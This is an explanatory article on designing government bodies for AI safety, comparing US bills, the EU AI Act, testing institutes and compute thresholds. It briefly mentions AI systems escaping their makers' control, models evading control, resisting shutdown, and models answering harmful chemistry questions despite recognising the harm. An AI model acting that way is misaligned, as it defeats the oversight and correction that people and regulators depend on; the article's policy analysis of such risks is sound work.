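# Government bodies for AI safety and how to design them

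## What government bodies for AI safety do

Government bodies for AI safety are public organisations that write rules for advanced AI, test it, or check the companies and officials responsible for it. Most are only a few years old. Britain and the United States announced the first national testing institutes in November 2023, and the European Commission opened its AI Office in 2024. These bodies focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day, and on frontier developers, the few companies that train them.

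Government bodies for AI safety have little in common beyond their subject. Some can fine a company, while others can only ask it for access to a model. People who propose new bodies borrow from drug regulators, crash-test laboratories, nuclear oversight committees and audit offices, and disagree about which of these AI bodies should copy. Much of that disagreement goes away once the work is split into separate tasks.

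### Seven functions

Setting rules means deciding in advance what developers must do or achieve. Some rules set a numerical threshold. For example, Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, suggested that self-driving car software should have to be shown, with 95% statistical confidence, to have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million vehicle miles, a threshold based on 2012 US road figures. No equally simple measure exists for general-purpose models, so rules for frontier developers tend to require procedures, such as publishing a safety plan, more than results.

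Testing gives government bodies facts about AI models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds such tests, released a set of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the US government's testing body. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful ends. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best was about 67% accurate. They usually answered even when they had recognised the possible harm. No test can settle whether 67% is too much help to give a stranger. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to make the policy decision.

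That decision is the third function, approving or blocking. Under licensing, an activity is forbidden until a public body approves it. American drug law took this form after a Tennessee manufacturer sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, in 1937 without testing the mixture for toxicity. More than a hundred people died. In 1938, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to review drugs before sale. Approval can also carry conditions. Tutt imagines a regulator clearing a driving algorithm for motorways only. Officials can also issue an emergency order when a model already running poses serious danger, requiring the company to stop or restrict it at once.

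Enforcing covers the inspections, fines and lawsuits that follow when a company breaks a rule. A body can have strong rules and weak enforcement, for instance if it must persuade another department's lawyers to bring its cases.

Investigating accidents takes technical skill that a regulator may lack. In Brookings' *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, law professor Ryan Calo gives the example of Toyota drivers who reported that their cars had accelerated on their own. The US road safety regulator could not make sense of the software and asked NASA for help. NASA's engineers cleared the electronics in February 2011. Calo argues that this arrangement cannot last because NASA has other work to do. Reports in 2026 of AI systems escaping their makers' control have made the ability to investigate accidents more urgent.

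The last two functions apply to the government itself. Auditors check whether the regulator does what the law requires, spends its money properly and follows up on its own findings. The legislature oversees the whole system on behalf of voters by holding hearings, setting budgets, demanding documents and changing the law when it fails.

### Four designs

Most proposals take one of four forms. A department or regulator writes and enforces binding rules, with or without licensing. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence whose approval advanced systems would need before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). An evaluation institute tests models and develops methods for testing them, usually without power over the companies. An inspector general audits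 and investigates a government body from within and reports to both its head and the legislature. Legislative oversight is the work of committees, their staff and the audit offices that serve them. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee of both houses of Congress for AI safety. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) traces the idea to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946.

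These four are mostly answers to different questions, which becomes clear when each is compared with the seven functions.

| Function | Department or regulator | Evaluation institute | Inspector general | Legislative oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Main job, within the law | Drafts voluntary standards | No role | Passes the law |
| Testing models | Tests, or orders tests | Main job | No role | No role |
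| Approving or blocking | Main job, if the law grants the power | Supplies evidence | No role | Decides whether the power exists |
| Enforcing rules | Main job | No role | No role towards companies | No direct role |
| Investigating accidents | Often does it | Technical help | Examines only the body's own part | Holds hearings |
| Auditing the regulator | Internal checks | No role | Main job, from inside | Main job, from outside, through an audit office |
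| Overseeing for voters | Gives account | Gives account | Sends reports | Main job |

A department can perform the most functions in the table, which explains its appeal to people who want one strong body. But it cannot credibly perform those in the last two rows, because it would be judging its own work. None of the four designs is an obvious choice for investigating accidents. In aviation, many countries give this job to a fifth kind of organisation, the accident board, which finds causes and recommends changes but neither regulates nor punishes.

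The designs also depend on one another. An institute that finds a dangerous capability can do little if nobody has the authority to act on the finding. A regulator without its own testers must rely on the companies' claims about what their models can do. An inspector general has nothing to inspect until there is a body with duties to perform. So the Sanders–Casar department and the Slotkin committee could both exist, and each would arguably work better alongside the other. A government has to choose which functions to combine in one body, which to keep apart, and which to create first.

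### How the idea developed

In a 2014 paper, Calo proposed a commission with very little power. It would start with a handful of engineers working with experts in law and policy. It would fund basic research, advise other agencies and lawmakers, bring industry and academics together, and file briefs in court cases that turned on complicated software. Calo thought general enforcement would be "highly undesirable" at such an early stage. The problem he wanted to address was that many government offices didn't understand the technology. For example, Nevada passed the first state law on driverless cars in 2011, but defined them so broadly that the law also covered ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems, and the legislature had to replace the definition.

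In the Brookings paper, Calo also considered the objection that existing institutions, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the White House science office and the research service of Congress, could do the job. Calo conceded that they could for a while, but argued that an office that advises on one subject, such as standards, or serves one client, such as Congress, would be poorly suited to advising everybody. And if robotics became as important as cars or broadcasting, Calo argued, the country would want "the kernel of an agency" in place that could later become a full regulator.

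Three years later Tutt, then a lawyer at the Justice Department, described three levels of power an agency could have over algorithms. At the lowest level, the agency sets standards and sorts algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are, leaving the great majority alone. At the next, it requires disclosure, which can range from a confidential review by a few outside experts to full publication. At the highest, it requires approval before sale for the most opaque and dangerous algorithms. Tutt expected complex algorithms to resemble drugs, which doctors can show to be effective and acceptably safe without being able to predict their side effects from their chemistry.

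Tutt's case for a single agency drew on Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren's argument about consumer credit in the United States. They argued that bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but little motivation to use it, and that the Federal Trade Commission, which was motivated, lacked the authority. Tutt expected the same split if road, aviation and financial regulators each handled the algorithms in their own field. The same software might also be subject to different rules in a car and a drone. Tutt thought that leaving the matter to the states would produce a patchwork of rules, and that lawsuits would be too slow where harm was grave or hard to trace.

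The drug analogy fits general-purpose models less well. A trial can measure how well a drug works for its intended use, but a general-purpose model has countless uses, many unknown to its developer at release. Tutt wrote before such models existed and was mostly thinking of products like driving software and stock-trading programs.

Both proposals remained academic until the release of ChatGPT made the subject political. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license models above a certain capability level and be able to withdraw the licence. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework centred on an independent oversight body and a licensing scheme. Critics replied that the largest companies could afford licences but their smaller competitors could not. The AI Now Institute's *Why an independent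 agency and why the FDA*, which examined the drug regulator as a model, added that approval could be reduced to "check-box certification" and distract from powers that existing agencies already have.

Britain and the United States set up the first government institutes for testing AI in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and others followed. In the US, Congress did not pass a licensing law, and the administration instead placed a testing institute inside NIST, an option Calo had considered and thought second best. These institutes were quick to create because they needed no new law and did not threaten any company's products. In Bar-Gill and Warren's terms, they had motivation but lacked authority.

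### Who does what in December 2026

In the United States, federal testing is voluntary. The Commerce Department's testing and standards body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before a release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency and the Treasury share responsibility for the scheme, according to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, and the NSA decides which models count as frontier models. A four-member "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton coordinates the government's efforts,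 according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Binding duties come mainly from states such as California. Britain has left rules largely to its existing sector regulators and set up the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as a testing and research body without regulatory powers. The European Union comes closest to the regulator design. Under its AI Act of 2024, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict them and impose fines. The Act set August 2026 as the date for these enforcement powers to take effect.

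### Three kinds of independence

Nearly everyone who proposes one of these bodies wants it to be independent, but they do not all mean the same thing.

Some mean independence from the regulated companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest on tests that the companies run themselves or give to evaluators they choose. In September 2026 twenty advocacy groups asked the Senate, in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), to have government set the binding standards and require independent audits. They are worried about regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it oversees. This can happen without corruption, because a body that depends on companies for access to models, technical knowledge and its staff's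 next jobs has reasons to accommodate them.

Others mean independence from elected politicians, so that a test result doesn't change because a party finds it inconvenient. CAISI's recent history shows why they worry. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials described a request that the centre's staff report informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. None of this proves that anyone has altered a finding, but it means outsiders can no longer check. ABC News also reports the counterargument that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre could use both, as its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British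 counterpart's.

A body also needs some distance from its own earlier decisions, and this third kind gets much less attention. An agency that approved a product has a stake in the approval having been right, but if the product then does harm, an honest inquiry may have to conclude that the agency erred. Calo describes an example without drawing this lesson from it. The FDA approved surgical robots by treating them as similar to keyhole surgery, and some critics thought it had moved too fast. The FDA also monitored how the robots performed. Such monitoring can fail even without ill will, because people rarely look hard for evidence against themselves. American aviation deals with this problem by assigning crash investigations to a board outside the agency that certifies aircraft.

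A safeguard against one of these pressures often does nothing about another, and may make it worse. For-cause protection, which allows an official to be removed only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty, shields a director from a president. But it doesn't stop the director from growing close to the industry, and it makes a captured director harder to dismiss. Tutt admired the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for combining a single protected director with a full set of powers, but the Supreme Court struck down that director's protection in 2020. Funding the body from taxes instead of company fees takes one source of influence away from the industry and gives it to the politicians who write the budget.

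Control by elected politicians doesn't reliably protect a regulator from company influence either. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving Congress, complained publicly in late 2026 that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass those laws. If he is even partly right, companies can capture a legislature too, and a regulator that answers closely to that legislature will have the same problem.

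Dividing the work among agencies helps with some of these problems. Tutt cites the legal scholar Rachel Barkow's point that two agencies are harder to capture than one, but prefers a single agency with final authority, arguing that scattered powers more often end in "incoherence and inaction". That preference is reasonable for writing rules, where contradictory orders can do serious harm. The case for it is much weaker in accident investigation and audit, which exist to provide a second opinion. Even there, the separation is never complete. An accident board outside the regulator still needs the company's logs, and the president may be able to fire an inspector general who can criticise the agency's decisions.

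## Deciding what the body may require or block

A legislature that creates an AI safety body has to decide what the body can do when a company disagrees with it. The weakest laws only let officials ask for access to a model. Stronger laws let them demand information, set standards, stop a model in an emergency, or require approval for every release. The strongest ban some systems. More power lets officials act earlier against a dangerous model, but makes their mistakes more harmful. In December 2026, Congress had bills or drafts for nearly every one of these levels of power, but none had become law.

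### Voluntary testing and mandatory disclosure

Voluntary testing, the approach of the June 2026 executive order, needs no legislation. Participating companies get help from experts on weapons and cyberattacks. Companies accept it easily because they can leave, but their freedom to leave is also the main argument against it. The groups that wrote to the Senate with Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow. Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted a law requiring every company to accept them.

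Companies cannot withdraw from mandatory disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In a written safety framework, a company states which dangers it tests for, which results would worry it and how it would respond. California's law, SB 53, requires companies to publish a framework and to report incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out its law to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

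The most detailed federal version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It has three tiers:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report when it releases the model. It must also tell the government about critical safety incidents, such as stolen model weights or loss of control, within 72 hours.
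- A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the government. Every three months it must summarise the risks from its own internal use of its models.
- A company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by government, to judge whether its safety measures are adequate.

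A laboratory leaves the lowest tier only if it meets both the revenue and spending tests. One that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay there, however capable its models were.

Officials can require disclosure before they know what a safe model looks like, and the disclosures give them evidence for writing better rules later. But the company still decides what to release. It can also redact trade secrets and details of its safeguards from the public version of its disclosures, although the government gets the full text. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that relies heavily on risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the methods these need do not exist yet. If so, two companies could report the same level of risk using tests that nobody can compare.

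### Binding standards

A standard obliges a company to achieve something. The FRONTIER Act comes close to setting one but does not. An IVO must judge whether a company has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple expected-value reading, this test could allow risks that many people would not accept. A model that would bring $500 billion in benefits could pass with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is only $100 billion.

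Failing the test also has limited consequences. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO what it plans to do, the IVO has seven days to give an opinion on the plan, and the government receives both. The Commerce Department could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. But the bill's list of punishable violations covers refusing to hire an IVO, withholding access and failing to submit reports, not inadequate safety measures. Unless the danger is imminent, a company could receive a bad assessment, publish a summary of it and continue as before.

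The SAFE AI Act would go further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline in November and draft text on December 2. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it the strongest of the three serious frontier bills in Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Models would have to meet government standards, and government evaluators inside the companies would test them before internal use or release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

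The SAFE draft is also the first bill to deal directly with AI systems that help build their successors. It would let CAISI, the government's testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. As Hashim and colleagues read it, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which gives officials time to develop the missing test methods, but companies will release several generations of models in the meantime.

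Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar mix of powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026): mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Sacks has a point about incentives, because large companies could bear the cost more easily, as with licences, but that doesn't show that the proposed duties are unnecessary.

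Congress could also impose a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable precautions. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted one in September, along with the power to block unsafe models. A general duty can still apply as technology changes, without new rules. But it leaves companies uncertain, because they may learn what counts as reasonable only after something has gone wrong and a court has ruled.

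### Emergency orders

Under a system of emergency orders, companies can release models until officials find serious danger. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come through certain routes, such as help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading control.

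The Secretary would begin with a provisional order. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time. The company then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold one and decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. Congress receives each order within three days. The company can challenge a final order before a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order can cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators face up to 10 years in prison.

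Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court before blocking a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the outside evaluators (Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and the harm must exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. Politico traced the threshold's language to California's laws (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The court would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft doesn't tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

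A company has reason to fear an official who can shut down its product with a signature. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's explanation that Anthropic worries more about the government singling it out than about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone. The FRONTIER Act handles this fear better than Anthropic's draft because it lets the Secretary act quickly but makes the order expire unless the evidence holds up. Under the draft, the government has to win a technical argument before a generalist judge while the danger continues. Hashim acknowledges that the draft has better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

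### Licensing and prohibition

Under licensing, a model stays unreleased if the evidence about it is unclear. Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, 2026, would require approval before release of an advanced model. An advantage of the bill is that the approver could act on dangers that are serious but not imminent, and could do so before a company has released a model to millions of users. Companies would also have a strong reason to produce good safety evidence if they couldn't sell a model without it.

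Like other gatekeepers, officials who approve models can be slow, favour companies they know, or refuse approval for political reasons. They are also more likely to hear about a disaster they allowed than about a useful product they delayed. Approval at release comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes inside the company that built it, so the SAFE draft also requires tests before internal use.

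The bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would require more than disclosure but less than licensing. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, but their models would not have to reach a set score. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) says the aim is to give Congress test data for later decisions. The department would then have to recommend a permanent system, which could include certification or licensing. MIRI, a group that warns of extinction from AI, gives a supportive reading of the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* and notes that the department would study even nationalisation as an option. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that in September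 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

A ban is for systems that nobody should build, on the view that no licence condition could make them safe. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would forbid superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would seek international agreements to stop others from building it.

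The ban's scope is unclear. The sponsors define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system also counts if it could easily be modified to meet the first definition. Read literally, that could include models already on sale, which most people would not call superintelligence. The pause also has no fixed end, so opponents could prolong it by delaying the agency's budget or staff.

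### The bills side by side

The table gives the main terms of each proposal. A dash means the table gives no detail, though the bill may.

| Proposal | Trigger | Main duties | Blocking power | Penalties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar | Human-level or better performance across many tasks, or ability to disempower humanity; pause on advanced AI development | Follow the new agency's rules and reviews; remove dangerous capabilities | Ban and pause | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Pause lasts until agency and rules are in place |
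| MONITOR (Schiff) | Release of an advanced model | Assessment by IVOs | Approval needed before release | — | — |
| SAFE AI draft | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Meet government standards; accept government evaluators; report incidents | Commerce can block release and issue emergency orders | Civil penalties; liability to third parties | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months |
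| FRONTIER, July text | Over 10^26 operations, with further tiers by revenue and spending | Reports, frameworks, audits; IVOs for the largest | Emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an order, and prison if wilful | Orders on enactment; frameworks and audits after a year |
| FRONTIER, Trahan's revision | — | Assessment by IVOs; no binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models | — | — |
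| Anthropic's draft | Blocking only for imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Regular assessment by registered evaluators | Commerce must petition a court | — | — |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Over 10^26 operations | Take part in federal testing and hand over information | No deployment without taking part | At least $1 million a day | Programme within 90 days |

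In 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues proposed a bill to create an office that would review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. They also insisted in the bill that new requirements should not keep out new companies or cause the United States to lose its lead over foreign adversaries. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

The proposals also differ over whether states can require more. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Overriding state laws, known as preemption, spares companies from following dozens of different rules. But Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed and still harmful overall as written, because it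 overrode so much state law. The July bill narrowed preemption to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Anthropic's draft would preempt state law in a similar way and also stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risk. It would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. By December none of the three serious bills overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable political shift. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

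### Licensing without a licensing law

While Congress debates these bills, the executive branch has added its own controls. The June 2026 order depends on companies' consent, but the Commerce Department later turned to export controls, which apply whether or not companies agree. Under a 2018 law, the department can require a licence before a company sends a controlled technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States. Frontier developers have foreign customers and staff, so a model they can't export is hard to release in the usual way.

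Some people describe the arrangement as licensing that Congress never passed, because a company will think carefully before declining a "voluntary" review if the government can withhold an export licence. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Under the SAFE and MONITOR bills, Congress itself would create such duties.

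The executive route is fast and uses existing powers, but it gives companies much less protection than the emergency procedure in the FRONTIER Act. The 2018 law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action. Commerce can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, as it did with Nvidia's advanced chips in 2022. The test that a model passed or failed need not be made public.

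Executive action is also easy to reverse. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Earlier that month, Biden's Commerce Department had placed export controls on the weights of the largest closed models. Under Trump, the department announced in May that it would rescind them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the new administration shifted its focus from managing AI's risks to winning a race with China. By mid-2026, the administration was reviewing models for danger again. Companies and the people who test their models can't plan around rules that change this often.

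The July FRONTIER text would make the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other action taken on that ground. But an official who cited foreign policy, or a national security concern short of catastrophe, could argue that the clause didn't apply.

### The European Union's powers

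The European Union put its powers in a statute, the AI Act, which does not require approval before release. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the model's training data, with some exceptions for open models. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

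If the Commission finds serious grounds for concern about systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't require an imminent disaster, so the Commission can act earlier than the US Secretary of Commerce could under the FRONTIER Act.

*The Framework Newsletter 4.28.2026* (2026) notes that the duties on developers have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In spring 2026, European negotiators discussed delaying a separate set of rules, for high-risk uses such as hiring and for AI inside regulated products.

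### Which models the rules would reach

The threshold can matter as much as the body's powers. Engineers often estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). A model with 400 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens would need about 5 × 10^25 operations to train.

In Europe that model would be above the threshold and face the full set of duties. In the United States, neither the July FRONTIER text nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would apply to it. FRONTIER's duties apply to frontier models, so even if the developer were one of the largest AI companies in the world, it would not have to report on this model, and the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it. Whether MONITOR and the SAFE draft covered the model would depend on how their regulators define an advanced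 or frontier model. Sanders and Casar would base coverage on what the model can do.

This gap already contains important models. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released openly in 2024. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A law with a 10^26 threshold would not have covered them. Kaplan also wrote that outsiders have usually estimated the compute too high, so a regulator can't rely on public estimates to determine who is covered.

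The gap is likely to grow because developers keep getting more from the same computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 operations today would need 5 × 10^25 in under five months and about 1.7 × 10^25 after a year. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to consider such advances when they review the threshold, but only lets them raise it. Congress would have to pass a new law to lower it. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, and can also designate a smaller model that it considers just as risky.

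FRONTIER's method of counting compute has a gap too. It includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training, but does not mention the compute spent on a larger model whose outputs a company uses to train a smaller one. The drafters knew about this technique, because under FRONTIER an emergency order automatically extends to later models trained substantially on a banned model's outputs.

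Compute is still useful because a company can measure it before training ends, and it is harder to argue about than a model's abilities. It works best for deciding which models officials should look at, with a capability test to catch those it misses. If the law applies only to models above a compute threshold, a company can escape every duty by training efficiently enough to stay below it.

### A dangerous model without an emergency

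Suppose a model was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, above both thresholds, and is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software. Its developer has added safeguards, and nobody knows of any planned attack.

Under MONITOR, the government could refuse approval until the safeguards improved. Once the SAFE draft was fully in force, government evaluators would test the model before the company used it, and the Secretary could block its release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hawley–Blumenthal would require the company to submit to testing but let it release the model whatever the results. Sanders and Casar's agency would have companies remove certain capabilities, including unauthorised cyberattacks. The European Commission could evaluate the model and demand restrictions. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have no basis for going to court unless there was an imminent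 risk.

The July FRONTIER text is harder to apply. The developer would have to publish reports and, if it were large enough, face an IVO's assessment. Whether the Secretary could suspend the model depends on what counts as an imminent catastrophic risk, which the text defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. The Secretary could argue that the risk exists today, even if an attack might be years away. The developer would answer that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, since nearly every risk is present in that sense. Judges no longer defer to agencies on what a law means, so they would have to decide which reading is right, perhaps in the middle of an emergency. Congress could avoid this by stating whether the risk or the harm has to be imminent.

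### Objections and replies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has long argued that precautionary rules deprive society of useful technology. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it urged governments to act on demonstrated harms rather than speculative ones. Precautionary rules delay products and keep some companies from starting. They may also reduce safety, since a model that finds software flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders.

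Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that it applies to very few companies. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte presented the Act's link to large AI investments as a way to spare smaller innovators from red tape. That limit works well for reporting duties but less well for licensing, because delaying a leading model also delays everyone who would have built on it. However, the Act lets the Secretary restrict a model for particular users or purposes, so hospitals and software maintainers could keep using a model that the general public could not. ITIF's preference for waiting until harm is demonstrated is reasonable when the harm is small and reversible. The case for waiting is much weaker for a biological weapon, because demonstrating the harm would require a disaster.

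Developers who publish their model weights argue that doing so lets outside researchers find faults and keeps a few companies from controlling AI. But these developers can't obey an order to shut down every copy, because anyone can download the weights, copy them and remove the safeguards. California's legislature addressed this problem in 2024 by amending an earlier bill, SB 1047, so that its shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. FRONTIER's orders bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly works with them, which leaves out most people who have already downloaded a model.

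Such a limit is fair to developers, but it makes an emergency order nearly useless once an open model has been released. Any serious check therefore has to come before release. This is a reason to test the most capable open models, but not to license all of them, since most are well below the frontier and rivals already offer similar ones.

Safety advocates object that harm thresholds are too high. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, damage has to come from a single incident. A model that helped with a thousand separate frauds costing $5 million each would do $5 billion in damage without meeting the test. If the harm must also be imminent, officials may have to wait until they have little time left to act. Defenders of high thresholds answer that the power to shut down a company's main product invites abuse, and that a demanding test protects companies from officials who dislike them.

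Both sides are right about the power they have in mind, and a law can set different thresholds for different powers. A threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion is defensible for an order that takes effect before a court reviews it. It makes little sense for requiring better safeguards, a second test or a short delay, where a mistake sets a company back a few weeks. Most of the American bills don't grant these intermediate powers. Under the July FRONTIER text, a regulator that finds a model worrying but not catastrophic can order another assessment, and after that it can only wait.

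## Choosing between a department, an office and a commission

After a legislature decides what powers a safety body will have, it must decide who will hold them. American law offers three main forms. A cabinet department has one secretary, who sits in the president's cabinet. An office works inside an existing department, under its secretary. A commission has several members, usually five, who decide by vote. The choice affects how fast officials can act, how much influence they have with the rest of government and how easily a president can direct them. A large part of the appeal of commissions was that many had legal protection against the president dismissing their members, but the Supreme Court removed most of that protection in June 2026.

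### The case for each form

People who want a department want it for its staff and rank. Orynbayev (2026), in *We need a Department of AI*, argues that a single White House official could not do the work, and that the country needs a fully staffed department with its own arm's-length agencies to audit and fine companies. Civil servants who stay close to the developers could also draft new laws faster. Orynbayev, a deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan during the 2008 financial crisis, worries most that investors might abandon AI companies after another serious incident and cause the stock market to fall. There is little evidence for that forecast, but the argument for more staff doesn't depend on it.

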